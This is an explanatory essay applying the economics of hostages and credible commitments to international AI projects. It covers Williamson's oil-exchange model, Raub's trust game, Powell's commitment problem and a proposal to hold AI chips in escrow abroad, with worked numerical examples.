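# Mutual hostages and data centers sited across member states as credible commitments in shared AI projects

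## Why partners in a shared AI project need more than promises

In the economics of contracts, a hostage is an asset that one party to an agreement places within its partner's reach and loses if it breaks the agreement. The asset may be a factory, a sum of money or a hall full of computer chips. The party that pledges the hostage is the giver, and the party that can seize or destroy it is the holder. The economist Oliver Williamson used the idea in *Credible Commitments* (1983) to explain how firms safeguard a trading relationship. It also applies to governments that might build advanced AI together.

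In a shared AI project, several states pool money, chips or staff to build advanced AI, and usually limit what each builds alone. They may want to split the cost or ease the pressure to race. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments have to shut down an AI system and delete every copy of it, then agree to restrict new training runs to gain time for safety research. Whatever their reasons, a state that limits its own program comes to depend on its partners.

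### Three states and one project

Suppose three states, A, B and C, agree to merge their AI programs. A hosts the data centers. B and C close their programs, send their chips and best engineers to A, and pay a share of the costs. In return, A promises both full access to whatever the project produces. Suppose also that, in arbitrary units, this access is worth 100 to B, B's share of the costs is 40, and B would have come out 50 ahead by carrying on alone. Joining leaves B 60 ahead, so B joins. C faces the same figures and also joins.

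Two years later B has paid its 40 and has no program left. Starting again would now be worth only 10. A announces that access will cost a further 80. B pays, because it gets 20 from that point on if it does and only 10 if it refuses. Counting the original 40, B ends up 20 worse off than if there had never been an AI program, and 70 worse off than if it had stayed out.

This is called hold-up, which means using a committed partner's dependence to force worse terms on it. A could also send the foreign engineers home and keep the finished system. Both moves are forms of reneging, or breaking an agreement after others have relied on it.

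If B and C foresee the demand for 80, they will not sign, and all three states will lose the project's benefits before anyone has reneged. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) calls the general pattern a political hold-up problem: a state passes up a productive investment because it would let another state extract political concessions from it. A could therefore demand a vote or a military base instead of money. B is also tempted to cheat, since it could use what its engineers learn in A to keep a hidden program running.

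Each of the three needs a credible commitment from the others, meaning a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. A may be sincere when it signs, but B and C have to consider what A will want two years later, when their own programs are gone.

### Why courts and reputation may not be enough

Two firms in this position could write a contract and sue if it were broken. Between states, no court or tribunal can hear a dispute unless all the parties have consented, as the Oxford institute ELAC, which studies law and armed conflict, explains (ELAC 2023). States can give that consent in advance. Nicaragua relied on two such consents when it brought a case against Germany over arms supplied to Israel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, both states had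 accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the Genocide Convention has a clause that sends disputes to the court. A project treaty could include a similar clause. But a judgment against state A would have to take effect inside A, where A controls the only police.

Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. Many treaties let a member leave if it declares that extraordinary events have forced it to, and members then disagree about whether the exit was lawful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the example that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. North Korea has still not returned to the treaty.

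Reputation is the usual substitute for courts. A state that cheats finds fewer partners later, which is often enough to deter cheating when states deal with each other repeatedly. Institutions can strengthen this effect. Carnegie finds that membership of the World Trade Organization raises trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most reason to fear hold-up, because the organization helps enforce their agreements. But WTO members expect to keep trading indefinitely, so each has future trade to lose by cheating.

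An AI project may lack that feature. Finke, writing about treaties to limit AI, expects reputation to be the main reason to comply where signatories cannot physically stop one another. Finke adds that a reputation is worth most if trade between states with and without advanced AI remains profitable, which is uncertain. If A's finished system lets it do without B's goods, markets and goodwill, A loses little from B's distrust.

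The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state holding it could impose its will on others without serious risk of retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for the claim that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly accelerates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the related concern that a state might break the rules at scale for a short time and gain such an advantage before others could respond.

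It is far from clear that a state could gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to push the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below disastrous levels, which requires a series of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They write about how the United States might reassure adversaries rather than partners, but their account of reputation applies to both. States hold each other to account through repeated dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer depend on those dealings. Even a dominant state may want to be admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would be enough on its own to restrain it. A moderate suspicion that a decisive advantage is possible is enough to keep B and C from closing their programs.

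Governments also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A state's decision-makers are replaced over time, and those who stay may want different things once great power is within reach. B might trust the cabinet that signed the treaty but not know who will govern A when the system is finished.

### Powell's commitment problem

Better information from inspections, shared accounts and frank talks might not solve all this. Most earlier formal work on war attributed war to missing information, such as one side's ignorance of how strong or determined the other is. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that every state knows all the facts and shows that a bargain can still fail if a large and rapid shift in power is coming.

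In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight at any time, which settles who gets the whole stream but destroys a fraction d of it. The state that is about to grow stronger has to offer the other enough to keep it from fighting in the meantime, mostly through promises about later periods. But it can't credibly promise to accept less later than it could then win by fighting.

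Put A on one side and treat B and C together as the other. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits and that the odds today are even. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period from a fight. Now let A's chance of winning be about to rise to 0.8. A will soon be able to secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force, so the most it can credibly promise to leave its partners is 0.36. They can expect 0.4 by acting at once. If they care enough about the future, they act, although a peaceful split of the whole would have been better for everyone. Powell's general condition for this case, with Δ for the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning, is

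Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, the bargain breaks once Δ is above 0.25.

Powell writes about war, but the same logic applies to partners in an AI project, who have milder ways to act early. They can refuse to close their own programs or withdraw their chips before the system is ready, and this is wasteful too.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell reworks a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which states bargain over territory that brings military strength. The states never fight as long as each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes a risk when one concession shifts the odds sharply, for instance by handing over a mountain pass. By analogy, B and C would take less risk by closing their programs in stages, but this would not help if the joint system itself caused a sudden shift in power.

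Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that Powell's type of explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused it. This is a real gap in a theory of war, but it matters less here, for explaining why the weaker side cannot rely on the promise.

### When a hostage deters

A partner that has posted a hostage loses something if it breaks its promise. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) explains the logic using a two-player Trust Game. B decides whether to trust A. If B declines, both stay where they are. If B trusts A and A honors that trust, both gain. If A abuses it, A gains even more and B ends up worse off. Since A does best by abusing trust once B gives it, B declines and neither gains.

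Raub then adds an opening move in which A may post a hostage that it loses if and only if it abuses B's trust. If the hostage is worth more to A than the extra gain from abuse, there is a stable outcome in which A posts it, B trusts A, and A honors that trust. A posts the hostage voluntarily because B would otherwise stay out.

Three quantities describe any such arrangement. The value of the hostage to its giver is h. The gain from reneging, before any penalty, is G. The share of h that the holder would enjoy after seizing the hostage is α (alpha), which runs from 0, for something worthless to the holder, to 1, for something worth as much to the holder as to the giver. Forfeiture is the loss of the hostage after a breach, whether it passes to the holder or the holder destroys it. In Raub's simple game forfeiture is certain, and h > G is enough. Between states it is not certain, so a hostage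 deters reneging when

probability of forfeiture × h > G.

In the example, A can extract 80 from B and 80 from C, so G is 160. If A is sure to lose its hostages, they must be worth more than 160 to A. If A thinks B and C would back down half the time, the hostages must be worth more than 320.

Every term in this condition can change. The relevant value of h is its value on the day of the breach, which may be years after A posted it. Patell and Guest note that if powerful AI brings enormous growth, sums that look very large today may come to seem trivial. The event that raises G can therefore also reduce h.

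A holder may also seize a hostage from a giver that has kept its word, by mistake or on a pretext. A then risks its hostage whether it complies or not, and only the difference between the two risks deters it. If a breach carries a 90 percent chance of forfeiture and compliance a 30 percent chance, A's hostages must be worth more than 160 ÷ 0.6, or about 267, rather than the 178 that would be enough if compliance carried no risk. Raub also finds that when an honest giver can lose its hostage through bad luck, it will agree to post a hostage only up to a certain value. Disputes over what counts as a breach are likely in a field as new as AI, so this limit could prevent partners from posting hostages large enough to deter a breach.

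The share of the giver's loss that goes to the holder, α, does not appear in the condition, yet it affects how people behave. Raub gives the example of a professor whose university invests in his work and fears that he will leave. If a contract makes him repay the costs when he quits early, α is close to 1, because the university receives what he loses. If he instead buys a house near the campus, α is close to 0, because he loses a great deal by leaving and the university receives nothing. A high α compensates the holder for a breach but also gives the holder a motive to find one. A low α removes that motive but also gives the holder less reason to carry out the penalty.

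A state that has given a hostage still has something to lose if it later exploits its partners. Patell and Guest argue that spending a fortune to show good faith would prove little when a state could gain a decisive advantage, because a state that planned to exploit its partners would gladly spend as much to keep them calm, and the money, once spent, would give it no reason to hold back.

### Assets, deposits and exposure to attack

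The clearest example of a hostage between states is a physical asset in a partner's territory, such as a data center or a fuel plant. The partner's police can seize it within hours, and the state that gave it cannot get it back without force or a settlement. The three-state project's design is flawed because B's and C's chips are already in A, so A holds hostages from both partners and has given none. Proposals to place a joint project's data centers in several member states would correct at least part of this imbalance.

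With a money deposit, each state pays in advance and gets the sum back only if it complies. If the sum passes to the other members after a breach, α is at or near 1. The members can put the deposit in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it on agreed conditions, to make it harder to seize on a pretext. A deposit is easy to size and divide, but as Patell and Guest describe, a fixed sum may mean little to a state that has just become far richer.

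Exposure to attack involves no transfer. A state leaves its cities or data centers open to a partner's or rival's weapons, and the hostage is whatever those weapons could destroy. Here h can be larger than any deposit, but α is 0 and the holder risks retaliation if it strikes, so the probability of forfeiture is the doubtful term. If A demands another 80 from B, hardly anyone will believe that B would bomb A over it.

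### Chips and weights

Two of an AI project's assets behave very differently as pledges. The first is compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. Because chips are physical objects, A loses the use of its data center if B seizes it, and B may be able to use it unless A can lock the machines. How much this hurts A depends on how fast it can replace what it lost. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the fastest completed frontier data center took around 4 months to build, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows 12 months. Those times assume that A can buy the chips to fill the building. Where chips are scarce, the loss hurts A more, so h is higher.

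A hostage has to be something that its giver can lose and, if it behaves, recover. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, meet neither condition. They are a file that fits on ordinary storage drives, and whoever copies it has the model. If B seizes a copy, A still has its own, so A loses exclusive control of the model but can still use it. B can never convincingly give the file back, because nobody can prove that B kept no duplicate.

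Copies of the weights in B and C could still protect those partners by lowering G, because A gains less by leaving with a system that they also have. This would work only if B and C had enough compute of their own to run the model and their copies kept up with the version in A. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

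## Oil companies that supplied each other: Williamson's hostage model

In 1963 two rival Canadian oil companies, Imperial and Shell, agreed to supply each other with fuel. Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritimes, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. A government investigation later took such deals as a sign of collusion, but Williamson thought they were closer to an exchange of hostages. He published the theory as an article in 1983, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) works through both the model and the oil companies' documents.

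The value of α does not affect whether a hostage deters a breach, but it matters a great deal in Williamson's model because a partner that has sunk money into a deal needs protection even when the other side has an honest reason to pull out.

### A plant built for one customer

A supplier can make a product with general-purpose or specialized equipment. General-purpose equipment has a higher cost per unit, but the supplier can use it for other work if the buyer cancels. Specialized equipment lowers the unit cost to v, but the supplier must first spend an amount k that it cannot recover. The buyer places an order in the first period. In the second period, the buyer learns how much the product is worth to it and either takes delivery or cancels.

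Williamson simplifies the rest of the model by assuming that the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that the order is always for one unit. He also assumes that both firms care only about average results and that competition among suppliers holds the price down to their break-even level.

Let v be 0.3 and k be 0.1, and let general-purpose equipment make a unit for 0.5. Williamson's benchmark is a single firm that owns both the plant and the sales business. Such a firm would spend k and then produce whenever the product was worth more than 0.3, since by then k is gone whatever it does. Its expected surplus is

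(1 − v)²/2 − k = 0.245 − 0.1 = 0.145.

With general-purpose equipment the figure would be (1 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.125, so the specialized plant is the better choice.

Two separate firms can't reach the expected surplus of 0.145 if the buyer is free to cancel. The supplier recovers its advance spending, k, only from the orders that go through, so it breaks even at p = v + k/(1 − F), where v is the unit cost and F is the probability of cancellation. The buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than p, and the lowest price that meets both conditions is 0.5. Half the orders then go through, and each earns 0.2 above its unit cost, which just covers the 0.1 spent in advance. The expected surplus is 0.125, so the specialized plant gains nothing over the general-purpose one. The other 0.02 is lost because the buyer cancels when the product is worth between 0.3 and 0.5, even though that is more than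 it would still cost to make.

Sometimes the buyer can solve this by purchasing the specialized tools itself and lending them to whichever supplier bids lowest. Williamson gives the example of dies, the shaped blocks that stamp out metal parts. If a supplier misbehaves, the buyer can move the dies to another supplier, which it couldn't do with a refinery.

### The right size of hostage and the role of α

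Now let the buyer post a hostage that it forfeits if it cancels. The supplier values the hostage at αh and breaks even at

p = v + (k − Fαh)/(1 − F).

Canceling now costs the buyer h, so it takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than p − h. (Williamson writes m for this threshold. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, m is also the probability of cancellation, F.)

If h = k and α = 1, the fraction in the formula reduces to k. The price is then v + k, and the buyer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than v, as the single firm would. In the example, the price falls to 0.4 and the expected surplus rises to 0.145. The supplier can charge less because it recovers its 0.1 from either the buyer's payment or the hostage. The buyer receives the whole improvement, so it would offer a hostage voluntarily.

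Putting other hostages into the same formulas shows what happens when h or α is wrong.

| Hostage | Price | Buyer takes delivery above | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| h = 0.1, α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.145 |
| h = 0.1, α = 0 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.108 |
| h = 0.2, α = 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.138 |

A hostage that is worthless to the supplier leaves the buyer worse off than no hostage. The buyer cancels less often, but loses a hostage worth 0.1 each time it does cancel. The supplier gets nothing from that loss, so it still has to recover its investment, k, through the price. When h is 0.1, the supplier has to value the hostage at about 40% of its worth to the buyer (α ≈ 0.4) before the buyer gains by posting it.

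In the last row of the table, the hostage is twice the ideal size, and the buyer accepts products worth as little as 0.18, although they cost 0.3 to make. A larger hostage is always better at deterring a breach, but it can also deter sensible withdrawals. A state might want to leave a shared AI project because the project is failing, and a very large hostage would keep it paying for something that no member should want to finish. Williamson's rule, h = k, sets the hostage equal to what the other party has sunk into the deal. That amount suits a partner who leaves because the deal has lost its value, but it could be far too small for one who leaves to keep a valuable system for itself, since G may then be much larger than anything the others have spent.

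### When the holder wants a breach

Williamson gives three reasons why cash may not work as a hostage, although it is the obvious choice if the ideal hostage is worth as much to the holder as to the giver.

The party holding the hostage may induce a breach in order to keep it. In the example, the supplier earns 0.1 above its unit cost if the order goes through and collects a hostage worth 0.1 if it doesn't, so any small extra gain from cancellation, such as selling the same capacity to someone else, would make it prefer cancellation. It can then withhold information that the buyer needs while keeping to the letter of the contract, or do the bare minimum on a job that requires more. Such conduct is hard to detect and harder to prove. Williamson cites the legal scholars Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who used the danger of induced breaches to explain why courts refuse to enforce some clauses that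 fix damages in advance.

The buyer may also be unable to tell how much the supplier has invested. A supplier could take a cash hostage of 0.1, spend only 0.02 on the plant, and use a technicality to keep the remaining 0.08. Williamson thinks the danger is greatest when the supplier could use its plant to enter the buyer's line of business. The host of a shared AI project is in this position, because a data center built for the partners would serve the host's own program just as well.

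No contract covers everything that may happen, and even an honest supplier can drive a hard bargain over what the contract leaves out.

Williamson is known for advising the giver to pledge something that the holder does not want. If a king loves his two daughters equally and has to hand one over, he should send the one the other side would be less tempted to keep. Williamson gives this advice for cases in which cancellations are not a concern and the supplier only wants to tell reliable customers from bad credit risks. A reliable customer is willing to post a hostage because it does not expect to lose it, and setting α (the share of the hostage's value that the holder would receive) at 0 removes the supplier's incentive to contrive a breach to keep the hostage. Where the concern is what the buyer will do once the supplier has built the plant, Williamson wants α at 1 and looks for other ways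 to protect the giver.

The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, makes a broader case for a low α. He imagines a contract to deliver a hundred bushels of rice in a month at ten dollars a bushel. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has a reason to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has a reason to refuse delivery. So the buyer sends his eldest son to stay with the seller until he has accepted the rice and paid for it. The son is precious to the buyer, but the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

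Friedman is right about the temptation, but the seller still bears a risk. If the buyer refuses delivery, the seller is left with a thousand dollars' worth of rice going bad and a boy who is of no value to him. If he sees any chance of this, he will charge more from the start, as the supplier in Williamson's model does when α is 0.

### When the giver can spare the hostage

A hostage can also fail because the giver does not value it enough. Friedman tells the story of John Marshall, a minor baron in England's 12th-century civil war, who held Newbury Castle for Matilda against King Stephen. After Stephen's first attack failed, John offered to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days. Stephen agreed on the condition that John hand over his second son, William, as a hostage.

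John used the truce to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill William, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. William survived, and decades later he governed England as regent for a child king. The story comes from a biography written shortly after William's death.

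Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated what the hostage was worth to John. This may be so, but John made his boast after he had broken the deal. A holder can't observe h directly, and the giver has an incentive to exaggerate it when posting the hostage and to play it down after a breach.

Stephen was also partly responsible for the failure. Killing William would have gained him nothing once the castle had been resupplied, and he had come to like the boy. Friedman suggests that John might have kept his word if Stephen had been known for carrying out such threats. Even a father who adored his son could take the risk if he was confident that the king would not act. Williamson's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the hostage is lost whenever the buyer cancels.

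Friedman compares this with a Norse myth in which the hostage failed for a different reason. The wolf Fenrir let the gods bind him only after the god Tyr had put his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods broke their promise to free him, and Fenrir bit the hand off. Tyr surely valued his hand, and the wolf carried out the penalty at once, but having Fenrir bound (G) was worth more to the gods than Tyr's hand (h).

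### Binding, compensating and signaling

Williamson and Friedman disagree about α partly because they want hostages to serve different purposes. Raub (2004) distinguishes three such purposes and combines them in one model. A hostage binds its giver by giving it more to lose from a breach. It compensates the holder if the deal goes wrong. It can also signal something about the giver that the holder cannot observe, such as whether the giver has any opportunity to cheat.

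The need for compensation depends on how often deals fail for reasons that are nobody's fault. The professor in Raub's example might fall ill after his university has invested in his work. If such bad luck is rare, the hostage only needs to bind the giver, and α can be 0. If it is common, the holder will not enter the deal unless the hostage also covers some of its losses. This is why α matters so much in Williamson's example, where buyers often cancel through no fault of their own, because the product has turned out to be worth little. Laboratory experiments also suggest that compensation strongly affects whether people cooperate.

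To signal reliability, a hostage must also be easier for a reliable giver to post than for an unreliable one, even apart from the risk of losing it. If the professor secretly expects an offer from another city, buying a house near the campus weakens his bargaining position with the other university. A professor with no such prospects doesn't face this disadvantage, so his university can treat the purchase as some evidence that he will stay. If both types can post a hostage equally easily, both may do so, and the holder learns nothing. A state that secretly plans to exploit its partners in an AI project may find it no harder than an honest state to send a deposit or build a data center abroad. Partners should therefore count on such pledges to bind or compensate, but should not read much into a state's willingness to make them.

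The costs of arranging a hostage also limit its use. Among these costs, Raub includes legal fees, being unable to use the asset while it is tied up, and the risk that the holder does not return it. If these costs exceed what the giver expects to gain from cooperation, it won't post a hostage.

### Two suppliers, two hostages

A buyer can reassure a supplier by investing in something that is useful only while the deal lasts, without handing anything over. Williamson describes Goldberg and Erickson's study of a coke producer and its customer, a calciner, which processes coke by heating it. The calciner had built its plant on land leased from the producer, and it bought the coke at about a quarter of the market price. Goldberg and Erickson suspected the rent was above the market rate, which would mean the calciner paid much of its bill through the lease and had good reason to keep buying.

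The oil companies' arrangement went further, because each firm was both a buyer and a supplier. A refiner that agrees to supply a rival builds a larger plant than it otherwise would. Williamson calls this extra capacity a dedicated asset, meaning one that a firm adds only because it expects to sell a large amount to one customer. If that customer leaves early, the firm can sell the surplus capacity only at distress prices.

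If Shell stops taking Imperial's fuel in the Maritimes, Imperial can refuse Shell's fuel in Montreal, leaving the capacity that Shell added there idle. That capacity is Shell's hostage to Imperial, and Imperial's extra capacity in the Maritimes is its hostage to Shell. Each firm can strand the other's plant but cannot take it, so α is effectively 0. A firm that contrived a breach would gain no plant and would put its own at risk.

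The arrangement also changes how each firm responds to a bad market. A firm that only buys gains the value of the fuel minus the price. A firm that only sells gains the price minus v, the cost of making the fuel. For a firm that does both with the same partner, the price cancels out, leaving the value of the fuel minus v. Each firm therefore wants to continue trading whenever the fuel is worth more than it costs to make.

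Williamson illustrates this with a price of 2 and a unit cost of 1. The fuel may be worth 4, slightly less than 2 (1.9 in the table), or nothing.

| Value of the fuel | Gain to a firm that only buys | Gain to a firm that only sells | Gain to a firm that does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

In the middle case, a firm that only buys would cancel to avoid losing 0.1, and its supplier would lose 1. A firm that both buys and sells accepts the small loss on its purchases because it would lose more by giving up its sales. When the fuel is worth nothing, both firms want to stop, as they should.

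With the earlier figures, v = 0.3 and k = 0.1, each firm's expected gain from the exchange is again 0.145. The two firms get the full benefit of the specialized plant even though α is 0. In one-way trade, a worthless hostage did harm because every cancellation destroyed it. Under the exchange, trade stops only when the fuel is no longer worth making, and each firm then loses only the k it has already spent.

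This result holds only if both firms are equally exposed. If Shell could use general-purpose plant at a unit cost of 0.5, it would want to stop the exchange whenever the fuel was worth less than 0.5, while Imperial would want to continue down to 0.3. The value of fuel in the two markets also has to rise and fall together. If fuel is worth 0.9 in the Maritimes and 0.2 in Montreal, Shell gains 0.6 from the exchange and Imperial loses 0.1. Williamson adds that the firms' exposure can become unequal over time. A refiner that is close to full capacity without its partner's orders has little to lose from a split, while a partner with spare capacity has a lot to lose. Similarly, a state that could fill its data center with its own work would have little to lose if a joint AI project collapsed.

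### Hostages or collusion

Competition authorities have long been suspicious of exchanges between rivals. In 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the largest American petroleum firms, arguing that exchanges tied them together in ways that helped them act like a cartel. Much of Williamson's evidence comes from the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission's *The state of competition in the Canadian petroleum industry* (1981). This document was a statement of evidence submitted to the commission in an inquiry under Canadian competition law, not a ruling, and it quoted contracts and internal memos that companies normally keep secret.

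The Canadian investigators had four complaints. Through exchanges, rivals learned about each other's investment and marketing plans, and large firms could control small ones through the terms of supply. Firms also had to invest enough in refining or distribution, which the investigators called an entry fee, or they got no supply or worse terms. An internal Gulf document compared this investment to the ante in a card game. Finally, the agreements limited how fast a partner could grow. When Imperial renewed its agreement with Shell in 1972, it added a price penalty if Shell expanded faster than normal in the Maritimes, and generally barred Shell from buying fuel for the region from anyone else.

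Williamson sets the first two complaints aside because they would apply to any long-term supply contract between rivals. He reads the entry fee as a hostage. A firm that has built nothing can walk away at no cost, so a supplier has good reason to charge it more. The best support for this reading is a Shell document from the same files. When Imperial complained that Shell had invested too little in the Maritimes, Shell answered that "we have invested in Montreal and by exchange invested in the Maritimes". Shell evidently saw its Montreal plant as its stake in the Maritimes.

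Exchanges save each firm the cost of shipping fuel across the country, but Williamson finds this usual defense insufficient, because ordinary one-way purchases would save as much and a central market could match buyers with sellers. Oil companies instead negotiated with particular partners, which makes sense if each wanted one with something to lose.

The limits on growth are harder to explain innocently. Williamson suggests that they kept the two sides evenly exposed, since a fast-growing Shell might build its own refinery in the Maritimes and abandon the exchange. He concedes that they could also have helped divide the market, and that an exchange can both balance exposure and divide a market. A hostage makes any agreement harder to leave, including one to keep prices high.

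Williamson considers the collusive reading plausible only if the market is highly concentrated and hard to enter. He considers the efficient reading more likely if the exchange is long-term and takes up a significant share of each plant's capacity, and if a plant of efficient size is large relative to the amount traded. He does not give these figures for Imperial and Shell. Nor does he compare exchanges with one-way contracts to see which broke down more often. His evidence shows that the hostage reading fits what the companies wrote, but not that hostages kept the exchange going.

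The agreement lasted from 1963 until at least its renewal in 1972, with a renegotiation in 1967, but it did not stop Imperial from pressing Shell for better terms. Shell's notes describe Imperial as resentful that Shell had built up a market using Imperial's facilities, and determined to be as tough as it could. This could have been a mild hold-up or a fair attempt to restore the balance, depending on how much Shell could still hurt Imperial in Montreal, which the documents Williamson quotes don't establish.

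Canadian authorities treated the industry less harshly than the 1981 evidence might suggest. According to Morrow's *The Petroleum Inquiry Report*, the commission rejected the allegation that oil companies had overcharged the public in the years up to 1973 in its final report of 1986. That finding was about prices and did not by itself clear the exchanges. In a later case before Canada's Competition Tribunal involving Imperial and Texaco, a draft consent order provided for the sale of a refinery in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia, but allowed Imperial to continue a reciprocal supply agreement based there.

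## Chips held abroad as a pledge: the compute escrow proposal

Imperial and Shell could leave each other's refineries idle but could not take them. A state that kept its AI chips in another country would risk more, because the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest explore such a pledge for the United States, which would house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the US broke a promise not to threaten the survival of other states, the host could keep or destroy the chips.

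The US would make this promise to its adversaries. A rival that expects the US to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before the AI is ready, even at the risk of nuclear war. This is a case of Powell's commitment problem. Patell and Guest want the US to be able to show that it would not use such an advantage. They call the idea speculative, think the US is very unlikely to agree today, and say it is far from obvious that the US should give up so much sovereignty. They also warn that a state able to bind itself may be pressured into other, less reasonable promises.

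A state can back its word by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, in several ways. It can spend money at once, or commit itself to spending later whatever happens. It can expose itself to a penalty, such as public disgrace, that it suffers only if it breaks its word. Or, as in an escrow, it can give something up at the start and recover it through good behavior.

### The model, step by step

Patell and Guest compare these costs in a game between State A, which is about to build powerful AI, and State B, which fears it.

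1. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A restrained state gains nothing from dominating B. An aggressive state gains G.
2. A sends a signal, which may be money spent, a pledge or nothing at all.
3. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If B has not attacked, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, B loses V_B, which is larger than c. If it doesn't, neither side gains or loses anything.

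(The paper writes V_D for G and m for the size of the signal or pledge.)

Let c be 10, V_B be 100 and G be 60. B can attack and lose 10 for certain, or wait and risk losing 100. It attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 10 percent.

The table shows the result for an aggressive A if it sends nothing, permanently spends 60, or pledges 60 that it recovers if it holds back. In the model, A also loses the pledge if B attacks.

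| A's signal | B attacks | A exploits its advantage | A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 spent for good | −70 | 0 | −60 |
| 60 pledged | −70 | 0 | 0 |

Spending the money lowers every outcome by 60, so A is still 60 better off exploiting its advantage than holding back, just as it would be if it had spent nothing.

B cannot learn whether A is restrained or aggressive from A's willingness to pay. If B attacks any state that pays nothing, a restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid losing 10 in an attack. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and gain 60 later. An aggressive state would therefore pay any sum that a restrained state would. The argument also covers costs that fall due later whatever A does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.

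A pledge changes A's choice at the last step. With 60 pledged, an aggressive A would gain 60 from domination and lose 60 in chips, so it has no reason to go ahead. With only 50 pledged, it would come out 10 ahead. In the report's terms, the aggressive state holds back only if

h ≥ G.

The restrained state would hold back even without the pledge. Both kinds of state post it because B would otherwise attack, so B never learns which kind it faces. In Raub's terms, the pledge binds A without signaling which kind of state A is.

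Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, B will build powerful AI of its own. Suppose it counts this danger as a loss of 15 and B demands a pledge of 70. The aggressive state can refuse and suffer an attack (−10), post the pledge and exploit its advantage (60 − 70 = −10), or post it and hold back (−15). It gains nothing by posting the pledge, so it may as well refuse. If it does, only restrained states post pledges, so B can tell the two types apart, but B then attacks every state that refuses.

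### When intentions change

A's government may change after it has posted the pledge. Let p be the chance that a restrained state has turned aggressive by the time its AI is ready. If B waits, it expects to lose p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. It therefore waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B,

which is 10 percent in the example. At 15 percent, B would expect to lose 15 by waiting and would attack for a loss of 10, even if it was certain that the government that made the pledge was sincere.

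This limit, which Patell and Guest present as a way for a commitment to fail, does not apply to every pledge. If A has pledged 60 and its next government would gain 60 from domination, the pledge restrains that government too, and p makes no difference. The limit matters if the new government would gain more than the pledge is worth, or if A has already recovered its chips. A pledge should therefore be large enough to restrain the most aggressive government that B thinks likely, which may want far more than the one that signs.

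### Partners instead of adversaries

Patell and Guest leave pledges among several states to future research, but their reasoning also applies to the three-state project. In that project, B can refuse to close its own program, so it doesn't need to attack A to protect itself.

In that example, B ended up 60 ahead if A kept its word, 50 ahead if B carried on alone, and 20 behind if A held it up. Compared with a project in which A keeps its word, staying out leaves B 10 worse off and being held up leaves it 80 worse off. B joins only if it thinks the chance of hold-up is at most 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 percent. A partner has less to fear than a state whose survival is at stake, but it can avoid the risk by staying out, which is far less harmful than war, so a modest suspicion may be enough to keep it from joining.

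The pledge may be easier to size, since A stood to gain 160 by holding up both partners and a large hall of chips might be worth that much. It would be no easier if the joint project could give A a decisive strategic advantage, because G would then be as large as it is between adversaries.

A breach between partners is harder to judge than an attack on another country, because a higher bill or a delayed software release could be either hold-up or an ordinary dispute. B and C might also hold A's chips themselves instead of leaving them with a third party. They would then have a stronger reason to punish a real breach, since they would be its victims, but they might also be tempted to invent a breach because they could use the chips.

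### Returning, sizing and guarding the chips

An ordinary escrow ends when the holder returns the asset. If A gets its asset back on a fixed date, or when its AI reaches a certain level, an aggressive A can wait for the return and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest pledging something that A can use while it stays in escrow, so the holder never has to return it. Chips suit this purpose because engineers can use them from another continent. Alternatively, the holder could keep the pledge for a long period after A's AI reaches the agreed level. B would be safe only for that period, but it could use the time to develop its own AI or negotiate a new settlement.

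Even a permanent pledge of chips loses value as better chips come out. A would have to keep sending new ones, and a state that planned to break the agreement could let its chips abroad become outdated.

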